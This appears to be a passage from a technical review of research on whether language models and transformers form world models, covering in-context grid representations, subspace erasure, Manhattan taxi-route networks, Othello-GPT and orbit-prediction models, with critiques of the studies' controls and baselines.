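Switching off attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B gave results that fit this account. Accuracy fell from about 0.90 to 0.40 without the 32 strongest induction heads and to 0.30 without the 32 strongest previous-token heads, but only to 0.85 without 32 random ones. Removing the previous-token heads destroyed the grid in the plot. Removing the induction heads left it intact, so an intact grid is not enough for good predictions. The account doesn't explain why the grid becomes visible only late in the walk, since previous-token heads work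 from the start.

Ransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (2026), tested whether the grid contributes anything. Erasing a three-dimensional subspace that contained the grid lowered accuracy from 89.4 to 69.5 per cent, while erasing a random one left accuracy at 89.7. Ransome concludes that the grid is part of how the copying heads work. But if mixing produces the grid, the grid's directions are combinations of the words' own vectors, and erasing them also makes the words harder to tell apart. A fairer control would erase three random directions within the fifteen-dimensional space in which the sixteen averages can differ.

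In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) looked for effects that a model can't produce by copying from its prompt. They took the final activation vector from a run on a grid walk and inserted it into a run on a ring walk with the same current word. In layer 30 of 32, this transferred 99 per cent of the preference for the word's neighbours on the grid, including those that had never been next to it in the ring prompt. However, the grid prompt was 1,400 tokens long and had probably shown those pairs, so the vector may have carried over a prediction that the model had made by copying from the grid prompt.

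A result in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) is harder to explain this way. Each position on the hidden grid produces one of four words at random, so many legal pairs of words never occur in the prompt. The model still favours these pairs, so language models may learn more about a graph than which words followed which. The grid in the plots is weak evidence of this, because mixing alone can produce it.

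### Questions that need the grid

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) asks whether models can use the grid for anything else. It calls a representation "inert" in a given context if it is decodable but the model doesn't use it, as with the idle lamp states. The researchers tested Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and OLMo 2 13B on grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. For each model, they chose a walk length at which the activations matched the layout especially well.

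One experiment varied only where the walk appeared. It was either at the start of the model's own reply, which the model continued, or in the user's message, in which case the model had to give the next word in its reply. The models reliably named a neighbour in the first case and struggled in the second, yet their activations matched the layout as well or slightly better in the second. Decoding can thus be equally good whether or not the model can use the information. Copying would explain the difference in performance, because an induction head looks up the current token, and in the second case that token is a formatting marker instead of a word from the grid.

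The other experiment required the model to use the layout itself. After the walk, the prompt gave pairs of words that followed a rule, such as moving two steps in one direction, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. The two words in such a pair never appear side by side in the walk. Accuracy on the 4-by-4 grid was about 40 per cent.

Even that figure probably overstates how much the models used the grid. The two-step rule puts each of the 16 words into exactly one pair, so six example pairs and the question use 13 of them. A model that avoids words already used in the examples can guess among the remaining three and be right a third of the time. For a one-step rule, where accuracy was also about 40 per cent, a model that names a random neighbour is right 33.3 per cent of the time.

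Learning the rule was not the models' main difficulty, since some exceeded 75 per cent on the same questions when the prompt gave each word's coordinates outright. Lepori and colleagues also found that the words matched the grid much less well in the example pairs, where the model needed the structure, than in the walk. They did not edit the activations. Their evidence that the representation is unused comes from the models' failures, and a model could fail even if it used the grid a little.

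Four reasoning models from 2025, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did better on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models among them answered almost perfectly when the prompt included the coordinates.

### Demonstrations from other grids

In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (September 2026), Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues raised accuracy without changing the question by putting up to 32 solved demonstrations before the final walk. Each demonstration had its own walk, example pairs and correct answer. The demonstrations used grids of the same shape but with fruit names in different places, so a model could not copy the answer from them. The walks had 48 to 80 steps. The researchers also excluded questions whose answer appeared exactly two words before or after the question word in the walk.

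Accuracy on the two-step rule rose in all nine models tested, including Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-12B. GPT-6.1-Terra, answering without written reasoning, exceeded 80 per cent with 32 demonstrations. Demonstrations from grids of other shapes also helped the Qwen3 models.

Much of the gain came from ruling out words. Shuffling the final walk destroys the information about neighbours, yet the Qwen3 models did nearly as well with it shuffled. The demonstrations had apparently taught them that the answer is usually a word not used in the example pairs. Shuffling hurt the three commercial models clearly more. When models chose one of the three remaining words, their accuracy with demonstrations was also above the one third expected by chance, modestly for Llama-3.2-3B and by a wide margin for the commercial models. The larger models therefore learn to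 use the walk.

Matsutani and colleagues looked for the grid with a linear probe W that maps each word's activations h to a point z = Wᵀh in two dimensions (four for a grid whose edges wrap around). The probe predicts whether words u and v are neighbours from the distance between their points:

P(neighbours) = σ(β − ‖z_u − z_v‖²),

where β is a learned constant and σ converts any number to a probability. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on the 4-by-4 grid, averaged over five training runs of the probe:

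| Layer | AUC, no demonstrations | AUC, 16 demonstrations | Probe trained on none, tested on 16 | Overlap of subspaces, none and 16 | Overlap of subspaces, 16 and 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.702 | 0.689 | 0.647 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.779 | 0.765 | 0.711 | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| 36 | 0.761 | 0.740 | 0.656 | 0.19 | 0.88 |

With demonstrations, accuracy on the task rose, but the neighbours were no easier to decode. However, the probe's baseline was weak because it used random activations, on which the AUC is about 0.5. A better baseline would mix each word's random vector with its neighbours' vectors, since mixing alone makes neighbours more similar, as the square shows.

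### The same grid in another subspace

The last columns of the table show that the probe's subspace moved. An overlap of 1 means two probes use the same plane, and 0 means their planes are at right angles. In the last layer, the probes for 0 and 16 demonstrations had an overlap of 0.19, and a probe carried over from one setting to the other lost about a third of its margin over chance. The subspace hardly changed between 16 and 32 demonstrations.

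Yet adding demonstrations changed the relative distances between the words of a given walk far less than rearranging the fruits did. A probe can therefore transfer poorly even though the network still represents the same structure, as happened with Othello boards in a scrambled notation before researchers fitted a rotation.

The four-word square shows how this can happen. Mixing puts the square in a plane with two axes, (a + b − c − d)/2 and (a − b − c + d)/2. If bird and sand swap places in the prompt, the second axis stays the same, but the first becomes (a − b + c − d)/2, which is at right angles to the old first axis. The words still form a perfect square, but a probe fitted to the old plane recovers only one of its two dimensions. Ransome observed something similar in Llama-3.1-8B. The subspaces from different walks were very similar when the words stayed in place, but barely aligned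 when the same words moved to other positions.

Matsutani and colleagues also found that demonstrations shift the average activation of all the words, in a direction nearly perpendicular to the probe's subspace. This shift can't explain the failed transfer, because their probe depends only on differences between words, and a shift added equally to all of them cancels out. The angle is also unsurprising, since almost any direction in a space of 2,560 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to a given plane. The low overlap between subspaces is better evidence that the representation moved.

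### Erasing the graph subspace

To test whether the Qwen3 models used the grid, Matsutani and colleagues erased it from the models' representations of the words in the final walk. They did this at every layer, in 20 rounds, each with a new probe. As a control, they made changes of the same size in random directions. The table gives the average fall in the log-probability of the correct answer, averaged here over the five grid shapes. A fall of 0.1 lowers the probability by about 10 per cent.

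| Model | No demonstrations: graph erased | No demonstrations: random erased | 16 demonstrations: graph erased | 16 demonstrations: random erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.134 | 0.269 | 0.125 | 0.092 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.108 | 0.143 | 0.061 | 0.044 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.012 | 0.116 | 0.062 | 0.050 |

With 16 demonstrations, erasing the graph did more damage than erasing random directions in 9 of the 15 combinations of model and grid, compared with 1 of 15 without demonstrations. Adding demonstrations increased the difference in damage in all 15 combinations, and the increase was significant in 12. Matsutani and colleagues conclude that demonstrations increase the use of the grid, though only partly.

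In the two smaller models, however, erasing the graph did no more damage on average with demonstrations than without them. The difference between graph erasure and random erasure grew because random erasure did less damage. If random erasure measures how sensitive a model is to any edit, the comparison is fair and the models rely more on the grid when given demonstrations. But demonstrations may have made the models more robust to random changes without making them use the grid more. The 14B model gives clearer evidence that demonstrations increase reliance on the grid, since the damage from erasing the graph rose from 0.012 to 0.062.

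The erasure was also far from complete. In layer 20 of Qwen3-4B with 16 demonstrations, a new probe still had an AUC of 0.683 after 20 rounds, down from 0.765. Small effects are therefore hard to interpret, as with erasure in BERT.

Matsutani and colleagues suggest that the move to a new subspace makes the grid easier for later layers to use. So far, the move and the improvement in answers have only been observed together. To test this directly, one could take a prompt without demonstrations, rotate the words' activations into the subspace that the model uses with 16 demonstrations, and check whether its answers improve. An improvement would mean that the location of the representation matters for its use. Otherwise, the demonstrations must help in some other way, such as by directing attention to the walk. In the middle and later layers, the models did attend more to the walk, relative to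 the example pairs, when the prompt included demonstrations.

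## Street maps and planetary orbits tested through model outputs

One can test a network for a world model using only its outputs, without access to its activations. A network that has learned a city's layout should give legal directions from any corner, whatever route the taxi took to get there, and those directions should stay legal for the rest of the ride. Vafa and colleagues formalize this idea by defining a model as having recovered a world if, after every possible history, it allows exactly the continuations that the world allows.

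Vafa and colleagues apply the definition to worlds with a finite number of states, in which each token leads from one state to exactly one other. A model that always allows the right next tokens, and no others, has recovered the full structure of such a world. But a model can come very close to this standard without tracking the state at all. Their example is a game like Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

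### Telling three intersections apart

Suppose a one-way street leads east from intersection A to B, and a two-way street joins B and C, where the road ends. A taxi at A can only go east. So can a taxi at B, because it can't enter the one-way street from the wrong end. Single moves therefore don't distinguish A from B, but pairs of moves do:

| Continuation | From A | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|---|
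| east | legal | legal | illegal |
| west | illegal | illegal | legal |
| east, east | legal | illegal | illegal |
| east, west | illegal | legal | illegal |

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, guarantees that any two states have a continuation that separates them, provided the description of the world contains no duplicate states. Causal states apply a similar idea to probabilities. Vafa and colleagues call the shortest separating continuations the boundary between two states. The boundary for A against B contains only "east, east".

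The *distinction* measure compares two histories that end in different states. Recall is the share of continuations in the true boundary that the model also allows after the first history but not after the second. Precision is the share of continuations in the model's own boundary that actually separate the two states.

Vafa and colleagues' *compression* measure compares two histories that end in the same state. For example, a taxi can reach B by driving east from A or west from C, and the same continuations are legal afterwards. Any continuation that the model allows after only one of the histories is therefore an error. Vafa and colleagues sample 30 continuations after one history and check whether the model allows each of their moves after the other. They count a move as allowed if its probability is above 1 per cent, and the pair fails if any move is not allowed.

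Compression is an invariance test on outputs, since the state stays the same while the route to it changes. A model that computes its predictions from the state alone would make the same predictions after either route. But the threshold makes the test strict, because a pair of routes fails even if a legal turn has a probability of 1.2 per cent after one and 0.9 per cent after the other.

### Taxi rides through Manhattan

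Vafa and colleagues took the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training text gives the start, the destination and the turns as compass directions. One set contains the shortest routes, another the shortest routes under randomly varied traffic, and a third random walks. They trained transformers with 89 million and 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on each set and kept the better size.

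The table shows scores from 0 to 1. "Detours" means that the researchers replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Linear probe for intersection | Compression | Distinction, precision / recall | Valid routes, no detours | Detours at 10% of turns | Detours at 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
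| Shortest, varied traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 / 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

All three networks do very well on the usual tests. The first found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of intersections, but it almost never completed a valid route when a tenth of its turns were detours. The random-walk network performed far better with detours, but it treated about half of the equivalent histories differently. It scored 100 per cent on compression when continuations were limited to a single move, so its errors appear only in longer continuations.

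Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk network by having it generate routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections. A program then fitted a map to these routes, using real streets where possible and adding nonexistent ones only when a turn was illegal. The resulting map has streets that face east although they are labelled north-west, and streets that would need flyovers.

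As a control, the researchers randomly altered turns in correct routes until as many of them contained errors as the network's routes did. The map drawn from these altered routes was much closer to the real one than the map drawn from the network's routes, so isolated errors are an unlikely explanation for the difference. But the control doesn't rule out that the network has the right map and loses track of its position, which would lead it to make a series of turns that fit another part of town.

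### When the past should matter

The compression test assumes that the past matters only through the current state. The current state does determine which moves are legal, but the networks learn to predict which moves are likely, and the past can help predict that. In the routes with varied traffic, earlier turns give clues about which streets are slow on that ride, so even an ideal predictor should treat some histories differently at the same corner. Similarly, a network trained on shortest routes should give almost no probability to legal turns that lead the wrong way, which lowers its recall. The measures are fairest to the random-walk network, so its compression score of 0.50 is the result that most needs explaining.

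The same contrast between kinds of training data appears in Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested the two original Othello-GPT networks, one trained on random games and the other on championship games.

| Training games | Compression | Distinction, precision / recall | Legal games, 10% of moves replaced at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.98 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 / 0.27 | 0.05 |

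The result for random games is consistent with the successful edits to that network's internal board. For championship games, the last column is stronger evidence of a fault than the compression score, because nothing about the players could justify an illegal move. Different openings may provide information about the players, as in Karvonen's chess network, and that information could justify different predictions on the same board.

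Vafa and colleagues also gave three-person seating puzzles to eight general language models. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it judged further clues the same way after both sets in only 21 per cent of cases. The best model on this test, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, scored 53 per cent.

### Inside the taxi network

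Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the large random-walk network. For each intersection, they averaged the activations of rides at that point and subtracted the average over all intersections. They then decoded a taxi's position by finding the closest match. In layer 18, this method was correct at least 90 per cent of the time for 99.6 per cent of intersections.

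The researchers also edited the taxi's encoded position inside the network. In each case, the taxi was at an intersection X, one move from its destination, and another intersection T was also one move from the destination but in a different direction. They subtracted the vector for X in layer 11 and added the one for T. If the network uses its encoded position, it should next make the move that leads from T to the destination. It did so in more than half of the cases for 94.0 per cent of the intersections tested. The edit succeeded in 93.0 per cent of the 200 cases used to tune it, compared with 8.0 per cent for vectors of random intersections.

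To test whether the network encodes streets as well as intersections, the researchers inserted an intersection's vector, gave the network a legal move and checked which intersection's vector grew most. This was the correct next intersection for 76.6 per cent of streets, and the correct one was among the top five for 93.3 per cent. The network therefore encodes most of the map and uses its encoded position to choose turns.

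Beckmann and colleagues attribute the failures to how the network stores positions. It packs more than 4,500 intersections into a small part of its activation space, so their vectors overlap. On an unusual ride, the signal for the true position weakens, and the vector for a wrong intersection can become the strongest. This often does no harm, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar vectors. If the wrong intersection has different legal turns, however, the network may output a turn that is illegal at the true position.

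Such rides are more common among the routes used to reconstruct the map. The start and destination of these routes are typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. Positions at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 moves from the destination make up 5.4 per cent of all positions on these routes, compared with 0.1 per cent in training. This difference can't fully explain the map's incoherence, because Vafa and colleagues report similarly incoherent maps when pairs of intersections are drawn as in training.

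A failed compression test likewise doesn't show that the network represented two histories as different places. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of histories and found that the network had encoded the correct shared intersection every time, although 94 of the pairs failed the test. When the researchers kept the same histories but moved the destination further away, compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167. The errors occurred later, in the long continuations.

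As a causal check, the researchers added the vector for the true position after every move:

| Test | Without help | True position added |
|---|---|---|
| Rides with only legal moves | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Success despite hostile detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 |

The improvement is good evidence that the network can use its map when its position is clear. But the researchers are supplying information the network should have tracked itself, and even with this help, more than a quarter of the rides with detours fail. Losing track of its position is therefore only part of why the network fails.

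Beckmann and colleagues describe the result as a faithful map with unreliable navigation. But if a world model represents the current state, the taxi's position is central to it, and losing the position is a fault in the world model itself. In Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's terms, the random-walk network has a causal world model that is local to the kinds of ride it was trained on.

The same method reliably identified only 12.7 per cent of intersections in the network trained on exact shortest routes, and 17.1 per cent in the one trained on shortest routes with varied traffic. Both networks still encoded the direction of the destination, and steering that representation changed their routes. This is enough for choosing plausible turns on familiar trips, and it explains why detours hurt their performance so much. For these two networks, the internal evidence supports the original conclusion that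 they lack an accurate street map.

Some of the random-walk network's trouble also came from too little training. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on the same routes for six passes instead of one. An ordinary transformer then scored 0.65 on compression and completed 85 per cent of rides with random detours at 75 per cent of turns. They trained a second transformer to predict the next token and also its own next final-layer activations, given the current activations and that token. It scored 0.71 on compression and completed 95 per cent of the rides.

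This extra objective addresses a gap in ordinary training, which doesn't force a transformer to carry forward a complete summary of the taxi's situation. Teoh and colleagues prove that a network that meets both objectives perfectly must do so. Adding the objective moderately improved the test results. A network trained to predict several tokens ahead also reached 95 per cent with detours but scored only 0.64 on compression, so the detour and compression tests don't measure quite the same thing.

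### Forces from a network that predicts orbits

A network may use a world model for the task it was trained on without building on it when it learns a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this with planetary orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict the planets' positions. Newton derived the ellipses from a law of gravitation that also applied to other problems.

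The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the coordinates of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet in our solar system, using the true force at 1 per cent of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of systems and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Newton's law for two masses at distance r is

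F = G m₁m₂ / r².

For one sample of the network's predictions, the search returned F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). Four other samples gave four other formulas, none of them Newton's. The search did find Newton's law in the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it used a different law for each sample. But a single fine-tuned network made all the predictions, and the samples were drawn at random from the same test data. The five formulas are better evidence that no short formula fits the network's predictions than that the network uses five laws.

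A planet's mass affects the force on it but hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so the force can't be calculated from the path alone. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by rescaling the forces within each orbit in the first experiment, and by supplying two true forces from every test system in the second. They also repeated the study with two bodies of similar mass, whose paths give far more information about their masses. The search still returned a wrong law, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, so hidden masses are unlikely to be the main reason for the failure.

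### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity that depends on a planet's state. To test many at once, Vafa and colleagues devised the *inductive bias probe*, which retrains the network instead of decoding fixed activations as probes usually do. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when many fit the data.

Their simplest example is a corridor with five positions, in which each token means one step left, one step right or no move. The procedure is as follows:

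1. Choose a world model, which here assigns a position to every sequence of moves.
2. Label each position 0 or 1 at random, and give 100 sequences the labels of the positions where they end.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these 100 examples, and collect its predictions for new sequences.
4. Repeat this with new random labels until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
5. Compare the predictions for pairs of new sequences across all the copies.

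If the network generalises by position, two sequences that end at the same place should always get the same prediction, whatever the labels were. Two sequences that end at different places should often get different ones. Write φ(x) for the state after sequence x, and m(x) for a fine-tuned copy's prediction. The two scores are

respecting state = P(m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) = φ(x′)),

distinguishing state = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)).

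Both are needed, since a network that predicted 1 for everything would respect state perfectly. The researchers rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. These are some of their results, with untrained networks that went through the same fine-tuning for comparison:

| Network | Corridor: respects / distinguishes | Othello: respects / distinguishes |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 / 0.74 | 0.71 / 0.84 |
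| Transformer, trained | 0.48 / 0.68 | 0.70 / 0.62 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network), trained | 0.78 / 0.92 | 0.56 / 0.61 |
| Mamba-2 (a state-space model), trained | 0.62 / 0.86 | 0.65 / 0.69 |

For orbits, the labels were simple functions of the masses, relative positions and velocities. The researchers compared the network with a learner that had direct access to these quantities. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar states.

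The Othello result is surprising given the near-perfect compression score of the earlier network trained on random games. Training the transformer on Othello did not increase its tendency to respect the board, and made it worse at telling different boards apart. But the compression test measures how the network predicts moves, its original task, while the inductive bias probe measures what the network learns most readily from 100 new examples.

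Predicting random labels is also an odd task for a network that represents a board square by square. Two boards that differ in one disc would have nearly the same activations, so the network would naturally predict the same label for both, which lowers the second score. The first score is harder to explain, because if fine-tuning relied only on the represented board, the order of the moves that led to it would make no difference.

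Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks generalise by the set of legal next moves rather than by the board itself. The trained transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing different boards that allowed the same moves, compared with 0.63 for boards that allowed different moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the board, it often got the board wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. A likely reason is that the vector at the latest move only has to support the next prediction.

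Training on moves did help the transformer with a separate task, deciding whether black or white had more discs. It reached an accuracy of 95.6 per cent, compared with 75.4 per cent for a transformer that started untrained, so training on moves must have left it with something closely related to the colours of the discs. The inductive bias scores show that fine-tuning on a few examples doesn't reliably produce predictions based on the board, but they don't show that the network has no representation of it.

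### Ellipses in place of forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the orbit result to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate's range into 7,000 separate tokens. Tokens for neighbouring positions start training with unrelated vectors, so the network has to learn which ones are close together. After training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the token vectors with an R² of only 0.86. A network can't apply a law that depends on 1/r² without accurate distances.

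The low R² shows that the token vectors lack a good linear map, but the network as a whole must encode position well to predict the next one so precisely. The more useful part of the reply is a set of new networks that received the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with noise added in training to keep small errors from building up.

Liu and colleagues varied how many earlier positions these networks could use. With 100 positions, linear probes decoded the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the probes decoded the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse. They call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

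If this is right, failing to find Newton's law in a network doesn't show that it lacks a world model of orbits. An ellipse, together with the planet's position and timing on it, correctly describes the same motion. The networks with longer histories also predicted more accurately. Liu and colleagues expect a Newtonian network to handle completely unfamiliar situations better, but they present this as speculation.

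The evidence for a Newtonian network is weaker than an R² of 0.999 suggests. Over a short time step Δt, the planet's acceleration a satisfies

a ≈ (next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δt².

In these simulations the force equals the acceleration, because the researchers leave out the planet's mass. If one vector contains the two input positions and an accurate prediction of the third, a linear probe can therefore recover the components of the force as a weighted sum of the positions, even if the network never computed the force to make its prediction. In Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's terms, the force may not be emergent, since it can be calculated almost directly from the output. Editing the force inside the network and checking whether the predicted next position shifts accordingly would be a better test, but Liu and colleagues used only probes. They also did not run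 the inductive bias probe on their networks, so we don't know whether these would learn new physical tasks more readily.

### Behaviour and mechanism as evidence

Unlike Vafa and colleagues, Li and colleagues leave performance out of their definition because they think debates about world models are about how systems work. A complete lookup table, like the one they describe for tic-tac-toe, would pass the compression and distinction tests, so a system can pass both tests without having a world model.

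A lookup table could plausibly explain actual results only in small worlds. In the Manhattan data, about two streets leave each intersection, so there are roughly 2⁵⁰ (more than a million billion) possible 50-move routes from a single corner, too many for any network to store. Success on long, unfamiliar routes would therefore be strong evidence that a network combines histories into something more compact, but it wouldn't show whether this is a map, a set of local rules or a mixture.

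Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, make the opposite objection, that internal methods are too fragile on their own. They borrow an analogy from neuroscience, that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. Their main concern is whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. A probe might find a state that tracks truth and influences output, but that state could be either a belief or a mere working assumption. Telling them apart requires varying the evidence and the practical stakes and observing what the system does.

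They also use Othello as an example, because changing the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours" changed what linear probes could find. They wrongly treat the board as a set of statements that the network marks as true, when the probes classified squares. Their worry about labels is still fair, but edits provide a check on the choice of concepts. Their argument about belief and working assumptions also has less force here, because an Othello square or a street corner has a precise definition.

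Friedman and Duede's demand for varied conditions applies to the taxi network. The edits that moved a taxi succeeded one move from its destination, but they would not have revealed that the network loses its place late in a long ride. Vafa and colleagues' tests showed that something was wrong, and Beckmann and colleagues needed the activations to find out what. Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods are useful once behavioural tests have established what needs explaining, though they expect these methods to play the smaller role. In this case, the internal work overturned the most natural interpretation of the behaviour, that the network had no coherent map.
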